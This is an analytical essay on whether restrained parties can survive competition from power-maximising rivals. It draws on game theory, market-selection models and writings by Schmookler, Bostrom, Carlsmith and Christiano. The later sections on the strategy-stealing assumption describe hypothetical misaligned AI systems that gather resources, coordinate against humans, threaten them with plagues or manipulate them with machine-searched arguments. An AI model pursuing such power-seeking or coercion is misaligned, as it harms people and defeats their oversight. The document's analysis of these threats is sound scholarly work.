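# Whether Unilateral Restraint Can Survive Competition from Power-Maximising Rivals

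## Who holds back, against whom, and what it means to lose

Unilateral restraint means giving up an advantage without waiting for rivals to do the same. A state may refuse to build a weapon it finds abhorrent, a firm may refuse to lie to its customers, and a society may keep its festivals and long holidays while its neighbours work through theirs. Evolutionary biologists, economists, scholars of international relations and writers on the long-term future have all asked, in some form, whether such a party can last when its rivals do whatever makes them stronger.

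Schmookler (1984) argues in *The Parable of the Tribes* that "no one is free to choose peace" when one group seeks conquest. He describes several tribes living within reach of each other, all but one of which want peace. The aggressor may wipe out one neighbour and take its land, or defeat another and turn the survivors into useful subjects. A third tribe may flee to a remote, poor place and leave its territory to the aggressor. A fourth may defend itself, but to succeed it has to copy whatever made the aggressor strong. These fates are very different for the people concerned, but each leaves the region with more of the conqueror's way of life and less of the peaceful one.

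### The argument behind the parable

Without the tribes, the argument has three main premises. First, the societies are in contact, so each can affect the others. Second, no common authority can stop an attack. Third, a society with more power, which Schmookler defines as "the capacity to achieve one's will against the will of another", can displace or remake a society with less. If societies also differ, and at least one is bent on expansion, the ways of life that produce power will spread over time, whatever most people would have preferred.

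The conclusion depends on every premise. Schmookler accepts that it depends on contact and anarchy, and remarks that even civilisations on other planets would face the same problem unless their terrain kept them apart. He argues less for the third premise as a general principle, relying instead on the historical record of conquest. This premise is the most open to doubt, because a society that can defend itself with few resources may remain weaker than its neighbour for a very long time without losing anything.

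Schmookler gives a Malthusian explanation for why any tribe would attack in the first place. Human populations tend to grow until something stops them, so a farming society must eventually either stop at its neighbour's border and accept hunger and early death at home, or cross the border and commit aggression. When many societies face that choice, some will attack.

Schmookler's argument is about which societies survive in a given environment. It does not require people to be wicked, or most of them to care much about power. He compares the process to the darkening of a pale British moth species after coal dust coated its surroundings. Predators picked out the light-coloured moths, and the species darkened over generations, though the moths never aimed to be dark. In a later article on OpEdNews, he recalled a Harvard psychiatrist who admired the book but kept reading its thesis as a claim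 about motives, which may or may not affect which societies survive.

Selection of this sort can be slow. Schmookler allows that weaker ways of life may survive alongside stronger ones for generations, even centuries, before a neighbour attacks them or a distant empire reaches them. Whether restraint can last therefore depends on the period being considered. A restraint that would ruin its practitioners in ten thousand years might be well worth keeping for the next hundred.

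Imitation is the odd one among the four fates. A tribe that copies its enemy's army changes how it lives, which Schmookler calls a kind of surrender, but it may keep its original goals and return to pursuing them when the danger passes. The strategy-stealing assumption concerns how far a party can borrow a rival's methods and keep its own goals. Under this assumption, a party can copy any strategy that a rival with different values uses to gain influence, and gain a similar amount.

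### Who counts as restrained, and who as a power-maximiser

Restraint here means giving up an action that would add to one's power because the action conflicts with one's values. A restrained party is any agent, state or civilisation that practises it. The definition excludes a good deal of behaviour that looks virtuous. The Romans mostly left the customs of conquered peoples alone, and Schmookler points out that this tolerance helped them, since a ruler whom people accept needs less force to hold the same territory. He cites Machiavelli's complaint that Florence lost its chance to be master of Tuscany by bullying its neighbours. The Romans gave up no power by being tolerant, so their tolerance was not restraint. The problem the parable describes arises only when decency means giving up power.

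A power-maximiser is a rival that takes whatever action adds most to its power, whether it wants that power for its own sake or for some further purpose. In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used two imaginary agents to show why the difference matters. A paperclip maximiser, a stock figure in writing about AI, wants as many paperclips as possible. It gathers resources ruthlessly but minds wasting them, because it needs them to make paperclips. An agent with locust-like values wants only to expand and consume as fast as it can, so it does not mind waste. In the questions after the talk, Carlsmith regretted the locust comparison and wondered whether "power maximizer" would be a fairer name, though the paperclip maximiser also maximises power.

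Nobody has met a pure example of either. A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that the first real locusts would be half-locusts. Carlsmith replied that an agent may gain an edge by starting to value growth for its own sake, as well as for what it brings, and may gain a little more by valuing it more. Schmookler describes the same process in early societies, which first fought because they needed room to live. The struggle then came to favour those "whose hunger for power exceeded their material need". The mechanism is plausible, but how strong it is remains an open question. A love of expansion can also lead a state into wars that it should have avoided even if power were its only goal.

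### Extinction, and the shrinking share

The peaceful tribes in the parable lose by dying, fleeing or changing. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes another way of losing, in which they could all survive and stay in their homes.

Bostrom starts from two scenarios. In the one he calls the mindless outsourcers, people have learned to upload their minds by scanning a brain in fine detail and running it as software. Engineers then learn to separate out mental faculties and plug them together. An upload that needs arithmetic can rent it from a specialist module. Before long it can rent eloquence too, and eventually it can outsource decisions about its own life. Some uploads would rather do these things themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, but they are outcompeted because they are less efficient. The process may end in an immensely rich and complex economy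 that contains no conscious beings. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological humans as such, but he is appalled that nobody would be there to benefit.

In the other scenario, all work and no fun, consciousness survives. But humour, love, games, art and friendship take time, and the fittest way of life might be unbroken drudgery aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

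Bostrom thinks the survival of people today, who have plenty of leisure, proves little because present conditions are unusual. Couples in rich countries have fewer children than they could support, and average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Uploads, however, could copy themselves almost at once, and the number of uploads might double within days. Unless something limited the copying, it would grow faster than wealth until incomes fell close to subsistence and nobody could afford an expensive hobby.

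A better objection is that play and art may be useful. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a signal that is hard to fake, since only a fit bird can carry it, and poems and parties may work in a similar way. Bostrom has three replies. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, which would not apply to uploads that reproduce by copying. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would supply the same information more efficiently than a poem does. And such signals also include gang violence and the ceremonial destruction of property, so even if signalling survived, the signals might have no value in themselves. There are also other reasons to doubt the scenario of the mindless outsourcers. Bostrom concedes that mental modules may work well only when closely fitted to each other, which would keep human-like minds competitive, and Carlsmith raises the possibility that consciousness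 comes with any mind that models itself well enough. Bostrom offers both scenarios as possibilities rather than forecasts, to challenge the confidence that evolution, left to run, will lead somewhere good.

He draws from these cases two senses in which one kind of agent can outcompete another. In the usual sense, the less fit kind goes extinct because the fitter kind gradually acquires what it held, until it has nothing left to live on. In the other sense, the less fit survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their shares of the population and of the wealth keep shrinking.

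Bostrom counts the shrinking share as a disaster too, because of the lost opportunity. He likens the fitness-maximisers to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter that others would have put to better use. Strict property rights might limit the damage to things the restrained party never owned, and that party might settle some new territory itself. But its rivals are by assumption more efficient, so they would eventually reach the remaining territory first.

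A party can lose share and still end up with more. Suppose a restrained party holds half of a stock of 100 units. If its rivals' industry raises the total to 1,000 while the party's share falls to a tenth, its holding grows from 50 units to 100. Bostrom accepts this point and gives the example of non-sentient robots that own property and enlarge the total. A falling share is a disaster when rivals absorb something in fixed supply that the restrained party would otherwise have used.

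A party can also lose while keeping its numbers and its wealth. Bostrom notes that some agents might stay competitive only by shedding the inclinations they cared about or permanently suppressing them. This is an extreme form of Schmookler's imitation, in which the party has nothing left to return to. Bostrom argues that if competition tends towards such results, the remedy is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level.

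### Waste and handicap

Carlsmith thinks writers on competition too often conflate two reasons it can end badly. One is negative-sum competition, which leaves every party worse off than they would have been under some agreement they could have made. Both sides in an arms race would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere, but each builds because the other is building. Carlsmith also mentions a race to colonise the universe in which every party burns resources to go faster, although all would rather go slower.

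The other reason is inherent disadvantage, a handicap that comes from a party's values and remains even when no party wastes anything. Someone who will not lie, cheat or steal has fewer options than someone who will. A party that must protect frail human bodies has a weak point that its rival may lack. Careful reflection on what is right takes time, and a rival that skips it acts sooner, even if it would be horrified by its own conduct if it later thought about it. The most competitive way to run a society may involve exploitation or tyranny. Carlsmith takes little comfort from the success of liberal states, because about a century of evidence covers very few of the possible political arrangements.

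Agreements fix waste more easily than they fix a handicap, because waste gives every party a reason to sign. It is often very hard to make promises that others can rely on, but no party wants the agreement to fail. Suppose instead that a party with humane values is racing locusts, and that burning a whole galaxy for fuel gets the locusts to the next one slightly sooner. The humane party would like both sides to stop doing this. A paperclip maximiser in the locusts' place would gladly agree, but the locusts would refuse because the burning is what they want.

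Many parties handicapped by their own restraint face more ordinary rivals. A scrupulous state and an unscrupulous one can both gain by not fighting, and a treaty between them may avoid a great deal of waste. But the scrupulous state still has fewer threats to bargain with, so it can expect worse terms.

Carlsmith concedes that the locusts are a slightly unfair example, because he can choose any rival from the space of all possible values, and it would be astonishing if none had an edge over good values. The rivals that matter are the ones that actually arise. There is also no single ranking of competitiveness. In his example, a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Whether a party's values put it at a disadvantage therefore depends on the rival and the setting.

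### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of negative-sum competition is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get the credit for discovering it, at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. Each of two players either holds back ("cooperates") or presses its advantage ("defects"). With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first player's payoff written first, the game looks like this:

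| | Other holds back | Other presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Presses on** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Pressing on is better whatever the other player does, since it scores 5 rather than 3 if the other holds back and 1 rather than 0 if the other presses on. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. Their result is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves from which no player can gain by changing its own move alone. If one of them then holds back unilaterally, its score drops from 1 to 0.

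Suppose the second player in the dilemma has locust-like values and enjoys conflict, so that it gets 4 when both press on and only 1 when both hold back. All other payoffs stay the same. Both players still press on, which now gives 1 to the first player and 4 to the second. No agreement can make both better off, because their payoffs already add up to 5, the most that any square of the table or lottery over the squares can give.

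So far the numbers have stood for how much each player likes an outcome. Biologists use them to represent reproductive success, and ask which behaviour will spread through a population. Their central concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy, which John Maynard Smith and George Price brought into wide use in 1973. Such a strategy, once established, can resist a small invasion by any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the exact condition. Against players using the established strategy, another player using it must earn more than any newcomer does. If a newcomer earns the same, the established strategy must earn more against that newcomer than the newcomer earns against its own kind. In the original game, pressing on meets this condition, because in a population where everyone presses on, a player who does the same earns 1 and a newcomer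 who holds back earns 0. Holding back does not meet it, because players who hold back earn 3 from one another, while a lone player who presses on among them earns 5.

The two readings can lead to different conclusions. A party may care so much about avoiding wrongdoing that it is content with a payoff of 0, in which case it faces no dilemma and makes no mistake. But if the numbers also measure growth, it will still dwindle.

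Real contests do not have payoffs specified in advance, so the analysis starts with how much ground a party loses by restraining itself, and how fast. A small or slow loss may not matter for centuries. If the loss is heavy, the next question is whether the party can postpone its restraint, competing now and acting on its values later. If it cannot, its survival depends on whether rivals can seize what it holds, since a party that falls steadily behind may still be safe if it is well defended. Arms races can wear down that defence, and races for new technology can make it obsolete. In races for unclaimed resources, defence does not help a party secure what lies outside its borders. Deals with rivals should be considered after these questions, and common rules after deals, because the terms a party can get depend on how it would fare without them.

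## Working out how fast a restraint loses ground

Suppose a restrained party and a single rival both put resources back into growth, and the rival's growth rate is higher by d. If the party grows at rate g, then t years multiply its holdings by e^(gt), where e is about 2.718, and multiply the rival's by e^((g + d)t). Dividing the party's holdings by the total gives its share. The factor e^(gt) cancels, which leaves

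s(t) = s₀ / (s₀ + (1 − s₀)e^(dt))

where s₀ is the share at the start. Because g has dropped out, a party growing at 1% beside a rival growing at 2% loses share exactly as fast as one growing at 9% beside a rival growing at 10%.

Suppose the party starts with half of everything and its growth rate is one percentage point a year lower than its rivals', so d = 0.01. After 100 years e^(dt) is 2.718, and the party's share is 1/3.718, or about 27%. After 500 years it is about 0.7%. The share depends on d and t only through their product, so a gap a tenth as large takes ten times as long to cause the same loss.

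| Growth gap per year | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 point | 49.8% | 47.5% | 37.8% |
| 1 point | 47.5% | 26.9% | 0.7% |
| 3 points | 42.6% | 4.7% | 0.00003% |

### One-off and recurring costs

If the party gives up a tenth of its resources once and then grows as fast as its rival, it holds 45 units against 50, and its share stays at 47%. If it instead grows one percentage point a year more slowly than its rival, its share falls to that level in under eleven years. Even a party that lost nine-tenths of its resources at once would keep a 9% share, and the slower-growing party falls to that level after about 230 years.

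A fixed yearly expense can have the same long-run effect as a one-off loss. Suppose two rivals each start with 50 units of wealth and grow at 3% a year, and the restrained party spends 0.15 units every year on a festival. Setting aside 5 units at the start would pay for every future festival, because 5 units growing at 3% yield 0.15 a year. The festival therefore costs the party a tenth of its initial wealth, and its share of their combined wealth settles at 47%. If the festival instead takes a fixed percentage of the party's wealth each year, it lowers the party's growth rate, and the party's share falls toward zero. Restraints are dangerous when the losses they cause grow with the party's wealth, as when it refuses to use a whole class of productive machinery.

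The party may get much richer while this happens. If it grows at 2% a year and its rival at 3%, each starting from 50 units, then after a century the party holds 369 units and the rival 1,004. After 500 years the party has about 22,000 times what it began with, but the rival has almost 150 times as much as the party, which matters a great deal if the rival attacks.

Three things can stop the restrained party's share from shrinking, and the first is an end to growth. If both sides stopped growing after 200 years, the party in the main example would keep its share of about 12%, provided nobody took it away. Growth at familiar rates cannot last very long by historical standards. An economy growing at 2% a year would multiply by about 10^86 in 10,000 years, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

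The gap may also close because the party learns to keep its rule at less of a disadvantage, for instance by inventing a substitute for what it refuses to use. If a one-point gap halves every 50 years, the party's losses add up to a finite amount, and its share never falls below about 33%.

Restraint may also bring gains. A merchant who never cheats may get credit on better terms and spend less on lawyers, and people who are treated decently may do better work. A rule whose gains fully offset its losses, like the Romans' tolerance, is not restraint. But many rules offset only part of their losses, so d in the formula should be the loss that remains after subtracting the gains from trust and cooperation.

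### Which investors markets select

Economists have studied this kind of competition closely in asset markets, where growth rates are easy to define. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that a firm needs only to do better than its competitors, just as a runner can win a slow race. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes him and surveys later attempts to check the idea, including Blume and Easley's own 1992 theorem.

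The theorem concerns investors who differ in what fraction of their wealth they save and how they divide it among assets. Each asset pays out in only one possible state of the world. If a single investor follows the rule with the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that investor eventually owns everything, and prices settle where they would be if nobody else were trading. An investor achieves this by saving at least as large a fraction as anyone else and dividing the savings in proportion to the true probabilities of the states.

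Maximising expected wealth is different from maximising the expected growth rate. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a correct bet doubles the money staked, a gambler who bets everything on heads for 20 rounds has an expected wealth of 38 times the original stake, but only about one chance in 27,000 of having any money left. A rival who maximises expected power in this way will probably ruin itself.

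In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley turn the idea into a survival index, which is the logarithm of an investor's discount factor (a measure of patience) minus a measure of how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth. In their simplest model, the discount factor is the fraction of wealth the investor saves each period. If two investors have equally good beliefs, and one saves 97% of its wealth each year while the other saves 96%, their indices differ by 0.0104. The bigger spender's share falls from a half to about 26% in a century, almost exactly what the share formula gives for a one-point gap.

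Better judgement can make up for saving less. An investor who believes that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time has an error term of 0.0204. With one such bet a year, an accurate investor who keeps 96% of their wealth each year gains on the mistaken one who keeps 97%, and in the long run takes the whole market. The index doesn't depend on what an investor wants the money for. A party with humane aims can win if it is thrifty and well informed, but it must keep putting off most of the spending that its aims call for.

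The result depends on complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible outcome. In incomplete markets, a trader with wrong beliefs may end up richer than one with correct beliefs. Blume and Easley construct a case in which one trader correctly expects an asset to double in value and another wrongly expects it to triple. The optimist saves more because of this mistake, and the accurate trader has no way to bet against it. The accurate trader's share of their joint wealth drops from half at the first date to about 2.5% at the tenth.

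If total wealth can grow without limit, survival also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. A party that soon feels it has enough will consume more now rather than save for a richer future. Its share of wealth can then shrink to nothing, even against a rival with worse judgement, if the rival's desire for more fades more slowly. Parties whose values include moderation may therefore be at a disadvantage.

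Firms that maximise profit do not always last either. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay their owners. Such firms keep only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts them, while firms that retain more of their earnings have a chance of surviving indefinitely. Pursuing a single goal other than survival, even profit, can therefore make survival less likely.

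### When competition wears down ethical conduct

Even a party that survives may give up its restraint under pressure. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) ask when tougher competition leads businesses to do this. In their model, each supplier chooses a price and a standard of conduct. The hard case is when customers prefer the supplier to behave badly, such as patients who want false sick notes or a dictator who wants weapons.

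Their main result is that the intensity of competition often makes no difference. It holds when prices can move freely, when suppliers care about the moral effect of their conduct in proportion to how much they sell, and when the cost of ethical conduct also rises in proportion to output. The supplier then chooses its standard, a, so that

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

The left side is the moral benefit of a slightly higher standard on each unit sold, W′(a), times the weight α that the supplier gives it. The right side contains the extra cost of producing the unit, c′(a), and the price cut that would make up for the customer's displeasure, φ′(a). The equation contains no term for how readily customers switch to a competitor.

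If a doctor's patients would each pay 5 more for a visit if she wrote sick notes on request, and refusing is worth 6 a visit to her, she will refuse and charge 5 less to keep them. Stronger competition makes patients more willing to leave, so she would lose more of them if she refused without lowering her price. It also reduces her markup, so she would lose less money on each patient who left. Dewatripont and Tirole show that under their conditions the two effects cancel exactly.

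If a regulator fixes a doctor's fee, she cannot offer a discount and can attract patients only by bending her standards. Tougher competition then erodes ethics. A higher fixed fee also lowers standards, because each patient brings in more money. If customers favour ethical suppliers, more competition raises standards instead.

The result also fails when the doctor cannot cover her costs. With a markup of 20 she can afford to charge 5 less, but if competition has cut the markup to 3, the discount loses her 2 on every visit. Dewatripont and Tirole find that very intense competition for such customers pushes every supplier, including charities, down to the standard of the least scrupulous profit-making firm. This happens even if only one profit-making firm enters an industry of non-profits. This lowest standard need not be zero, because workers and investors may have scruples too. Staff who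 accept lower pay to work for an honest employer reduce the employer's cost of being honest, and competition does not remove this advantage.

However, the model is static and leaves out how suppliers grow. The doctor who keeps her standards in a mildly competitive market still earns 5 less per visit than a colleague without scruples. If practices expand by reinvesting profits, she may end up with a tiny share of the patients even if she never changes her conduct.

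### Whether today's slack will last

Many practices seem to survive in the modern world despite their disadvantages. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and that this leads to pollution, medical bills and lost working hours. Some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Such cases suggest that d is often close to zero, or that societies have enough slack to ignore it.

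The slack may be temporary. Bostrom describes human nature as in an "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that the desires people inherited no longer lead them to have as many descendants as they could. People who wanted to maximise their descendants would, for example, donate to sperm or egg banks as often as possible. He expects that if technology and social organisation stayed as they are, people would evolve a direct desire for offspring or an instinctive dislike of birth control.

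A restraint could lose ground sooner through culture. Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control and whose women had nine children on average. If a group with that birth rate began as one person in 10,000 and everyone else just replaced themselves, it would grow 4.5-fold each generation and make up half the population after about six generations. This assumes that every child survives and keeps the parents' way of life, but in practice many people leave such groups.

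Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that rising incomes would lead workers to raise more children, until population growth drove incomes down again. Bostrom argues that prosperity has nevertheless grown for two centuries only because humans reproduce slowly and now want few children. If neither limit applied, as might be the case for uploads, a guaranteed minimum income would bankrupt any government that offered it. Even expanding into space at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially, while an unchecked population grows exponentially.

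Assadi makes a related argument that does not depend on software minds. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must stop rising at some point, and population growth could then push it back to subsistence. The modern era would then have been a short break between two Malthusian ages. The economist Robin Hanson calls it a "dream time". *The Delusional Future of Free Association*, in First Things, quotes his description of the present as "the most consistently and consequentially deluded and unadaptive of any era ever". Hanson imagines distant descendants shaking their heads at people who could afford large families but spent their wealth on advertised goods, medicine that did not make them healthier and education that did not make them more productive.

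The Malthusian argument suggests that an end to growth may not rescue the restrained party. When growth stops, shares freeze only if each side lives off its own resources. If the party limits its numbers and can keep others off its land, its members may stay comfortable while their neighbours multiply until they have only enough to subsist. If everyone draws on a common pool, faster-growing groups take part of the party's portion, and its holdings fall as well as its share. The party also has to enforce the limit on its own members, since a minority who had more children could do the same damage from within.

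One reply is that selection needs time, and modern technology changes too quickly to allow it. A practice must keep its advantage long enough to spread through most of the population, a process biologists call a selective sweep. By the share formula, a practice with a one-point advantage takes about 920 years to go from 1% of the total to 99%. Industrial society is only a few centuries old and has already passed through several generations of technology. Assadi cites the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a fair criticism only if the next war is different. Farming, by contrast, had thousands of years to displace hunting and gathering. It fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were less well nourished and more diseased than the foragers they replaced.

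The reply explains the present well but gives less reassurance about the future. Assadi notes that if growth slows, technical change must slow too, and selection will then have time to work again. Rapid change also protects a restrained party mainly against rivals with fixed habits, since a habit that succeeds in one century may fail in the next. A power-maximiser has no fixed habits, and its advantage comes from having more options, so it keeps that advantage through each change of technology, less whatever it loses in retooling.

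### Art and play as costly signals

If slack does run out, only habits that bring in at least as many resources as they use can last. It then becomes important whether art and play do this by serving as hard-to-fake signals. Prehistory gives that idea some support. Bostrom observes that people in the Pleistocene already had many such seemingly useless habits, so modern wealth cannot explain them. A display that wins allies or deters attackers could make up for all the resources it uses.

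Bostrom's objection that copied minds would not need courtship is less damaging than it sounds, because he also lists the quality of one's allies and the willingness to fight among the things displays reveal. Copied minds would presumably still need allies and have enemies.

His point about auditing is more serious. Lenders already give more weight to bank statements and ownership certificates than to a borrower's designer suit or Rolex. A party that kept writing poetry to prove its abilities would repeatedly spend resources that its audited rivals saved. Display would survive only for qualities that no auditor could check, or among parties who could not agree on a trusted auditor.

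Bostrom also questions the worth of any signals that did survive, asking whether they would resemble a nightingale's song or a toad's croak. Consciousness is a harder case than art because nobody can directly observe another mind's experience. It could serve as a signal only through some visible skill that depended on it, and only while no unconscious system could produce the same skill with fewer resources.

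## Deciding whether to compete now and act on values later

A party that loses ground by acting on its values could postpone acting on them. It would save, build and expand just as its rival does, then use its gains for what it cares about once the competition was over. A party that starts with half of everything and grows one percentage point a year more slowly than its rival holds about 12% after 200 years. If it waits instead, it still holds half, but it goes those 200 years without things it values, such as festivals. Carl Shulman has applied similar reasoning to the settlement of other star systems.

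Some values are easier to postpone than others. A competitor that skips a festival can invest the money and hold a bigger one later, but a state that tortures prisoners for 200 years and then stops has still broken its rule against torture throughout that time. Someone who wants as little torture as possible over the whole of history might accept the delay, but someone who thinks every act of torture is forbidden cannot.

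The best-known argument for waiting comes from AI researcher Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and that AI systems with goals nobody intended control the other 1%. The assumption is that a similarly sized group of humans could match whatever such an AI did and gain as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

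The name "strategy-stealing" comes from proofs about board games. In games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a sure way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, and both players would win, which is impossible. Stealing a strategy here means that each party works out for itself what the other could have done.

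### Ninety-nine copies of the rival

Christiano takes the mathematics from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game the players divide a fixed total of 1. The game is symmetric if a player's share depends on what everyone does, not on who that player is. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows its rival's policy, meaning the probabilities with which the rival chooses its moves. Taylor proves that the coalition can secure an average share of at least (k − 1)/k.

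Suppose k is 100, so the rival has 1% of the players. The coalition splits into 99 groups of the rival's size, and each group independently chooses its moves with the same probabilities as the rival. The rival and the 99 groups are then interchangeable, so each gets 1% on average and the coalition gets 99% in total. The coalition doesn't need to know where the valuable resources are, because the policy it copies already reflects whatever the rival knows.

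The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. Suppose five people each choose red or blue, and those who pick the less popular colour share the pot. Two of them form an alliance, with one choosing red and the other blue. If the other three split two and one, the less popular colour has one member from each side, so each side gets half. If the three all choose the same colour, the pair takes everything. So three-fifths of the players can get no more than half the pot, because three people cannot be divided evenly into pairs.

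A minority has no guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, everyone names a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular number share the pot. A majority can secretly pick a number at random and have all its members name it, which leaves the minority with at most a thousandth of the pot on average. Christiano gives a more familiar case, in which people gain influence by helping others who share their values. A majority can copy a minority that does this, but the minority gains much less by copying the majority. The argument for waiting therefore works best for a restrained party that starts out ahead.

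### What the argument assumes

The proof holds only if the total is fixed, so that any gain for one side is a loss for the other. Christiano thinks this is roughly true of the very long run, because what people can eventually achieve depends mostly on distant stars. Present decisions might speed up or delay the settlement of space by decades, which is a short time compared with the billions of years over which the stars change.

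The proof also needs symmetry. Each of the 99 groups must be as capable as the rival, as united, and no easier to hurt.

The coalition must also know what to copy. Taylor notes that the best way to gather resources depends on location. If the rival gets rich by drilling for oil under its own land, a group that drills under a barren desert will get nothing. The group has to copy the more general rule that led the rival to drill, and Taylor concedes that it is not obvious how to infer such a rule from another agent's behaviour.

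The copied strategy must also produce influence that the copier can use for its own goals. This is easy when an AI makes money by trading, because another AI can make the same trades and keep the profits. Christiano's harder case is a parliament with obscure rules, where a clever manoeuvre may advance one set of values but be useless to anyone with different values.

Finally, the result concerns averages, so a contest that gives the coalition a 99% chance of winning everything and a 1% chance of losing everything satisfies the theorem just as a peaceful division does.

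Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and concludes that it "isn't really true" but is close enough to use as a working approximation. In a poll attached to the essay, 23 readers put a probability on that conclusion. Their median was 28%, and only four gave it more than 50%.

In a comment on the essay, Lukas Finnveden traced most of the failures to three causes. Some goals make influence easier to gather, some contests lack the fixed total that Taylor's proof requires, and people want things besides influence over the distant future, including to stay alive and in touch with each other.

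### Goals that are easier to check or to rally around

A strategy may work only for certain goals, and this is the kind of problem that worries Christiano most. Suppose engineers can build very capable AI systems but cannot choose what the systems want, and the systems always end up wanting paperclips. Building one is then an excellent plan for anyone who wants paperclips and a terrible plan for everyone else. In a milder version, engineers can train a system to pursue anything they can measure. Carlsmith's example is clicks, which are easier to count than anything most people would call good.

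Institutions raise the same problem. If large groups of people work together best when they pursue short-term measures of success, societies that do so will grow stronger relative to the others. Christiano is less worried here because he thinks institutions are weaker than the people in them. A company of 10,000 employees may be much smarter than any individual, but most of what it gains goes to workers and shareholders, and bureaucracies are not very good at defending themselves or acquiring resources.

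Simple goals also make alliances easier. Two parties that can write down exactly what they want can join forces and pursue an agreed mixture of their goals, whereas parties still deciding what they want have to agree on who will control the joint winnings. AI systems with 1% of the world's resources might therefore form a single efficient bloc, while the holders of the other 99% fail to form 99 equally efficient ones.

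As remedies, Christiano suggests that the undecided parties could divide their winnings fairly and decide later how to use them, or keep a right to veto certain uses. They could also hold a lottery for control, and agree before the draw on how the winner should treat the losers. He admits these arrangements work much better among people who trust each other to behave decently. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that coordination might stay hard even in the long run.

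### People as a weak point

A party that serves living people has to protect them, both because they want to live and because they are the best available record of what they want. Doing whatever Paul wants is a very simple goal for an AI, but only while Paul is there to ask. A rival that wants paperclips can threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems that Paul needs, and he cannot threaten it in the same way. Christiano notes that machines may also be vulnerable, since they depend on complicated infrastructure. He thinks that putting people into cold storage until the danger passed would work, although most people would hate it, and he does not expect it to be necessary.

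A rival that can change Paul's mind doesn't need to kill him. Paul could protect himself by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions. But most people would find it far harder to give up each other's company than to keep away from physical danger.

Persuasion also gives some people an advantage over others, even without AI. It may be easier to convert people to a simple creed, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle one. Believers in the simple creed can then gain influence by preaching, and believers in the subtle one cannot copy them because their message does not spread as well. Christiano thinks this problem matters more than the threat to Paul, since it arises before anyone has built powerful AI.

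It is hard to say how much of this counts as losing. Someone who changes their mind after hearing a good argument usually gains by it, but Christiano would not say the same of someone who gave in to words a machine found by searching through every possible argument until one worked.

### Thinking first, and spending in the meantime

A party that waits because it does not yet know what it wants has to match a rival that does. In his comments on the essay, Dai doubts that it can. A chess player facing a much stronger machine may see that the machine is taking the better positions without knowing how to respond. The player can keep up only by handing over every move to another machine built to win.

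Christiano answered that the waiting party does not have to observe or understand the rival's plan, because it can use the method the rival used to find that plan. Dai objected that the rival's method is to look for the best route to a definite goal, and the waiting party has no definite goal. Christiano replied that, in the worst case, the party can look for a plan that would help with many different goals.

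That reply works well for money and energy, which are useful for almost anything. It works less well for resources that serve one goal but are useless for another. A country that copies its neighbour's logging may realise fifty years later that it valued the forest. Dai raised this general objection but withdrew it, because the plan is to finish deliberating before using most of the universe's resources. The objection still applies to anything irreplaceable that a party uses up before then.

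Dai also suggested that some decisions, such as how to bargain with civilisations elsewhere, might lose much of their value if a party thought too much before making them. Finnveden replied that only thinking relevant to those bargains would cause this loss, so a party could safely spend the competitive period on other problems, such as better cooling for its computers.

Waiting also takes patience. In another of Christiano's examples, the AI systems with 1% of the resources devote all of them to influencing the future, while the humans devote only a tenth of theirs. That leaves 9.9 units on the human side against 1 for the AI systems, which can therefore expect about 9% of the long-run influence instead of 1%. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, which the majority might recover by taxing savers. The AI systems gain this advantage only once if the humans set aside their tenth at the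 start and let all of it grow. If the humans keep drawing on the fund for present pleasures, they fall further behind every year. Dai added that even a single loss of this sort could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value.

### Rules against lying and cruelty

Scruples about how to acquire resources are hard to reconcile with competing now and acting on values later. A party that refuses to lie or to exploit workers cannot copy a rival that gets ahead by doing so. Christiano accepts that strong scruples probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He expects most people's scruples to be compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but says he is not confident.

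Dai imagined a worse case, in which the most efficient way to gain resources involves running enormous numbers of suffering software minds. A rival might even choose a cruel method so that decent competitors could not follow. Christiano was not sure this was possible. A rival that added needless cruelty to an efficient plan would use up more of its own resources, so it would gain only if imitators were a serious threat. This limit does not apply when the cruelty itself helps the rival gain resources.

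For scruples like these, the party must again estimate how fast its restraint makes it lose ground. It can still benefit from delaying action on its other values. A state might postpone festivals and cathedrals to offset the disadvantage of being honest, and so grow as fast as a rival that lies but spends more on itself.

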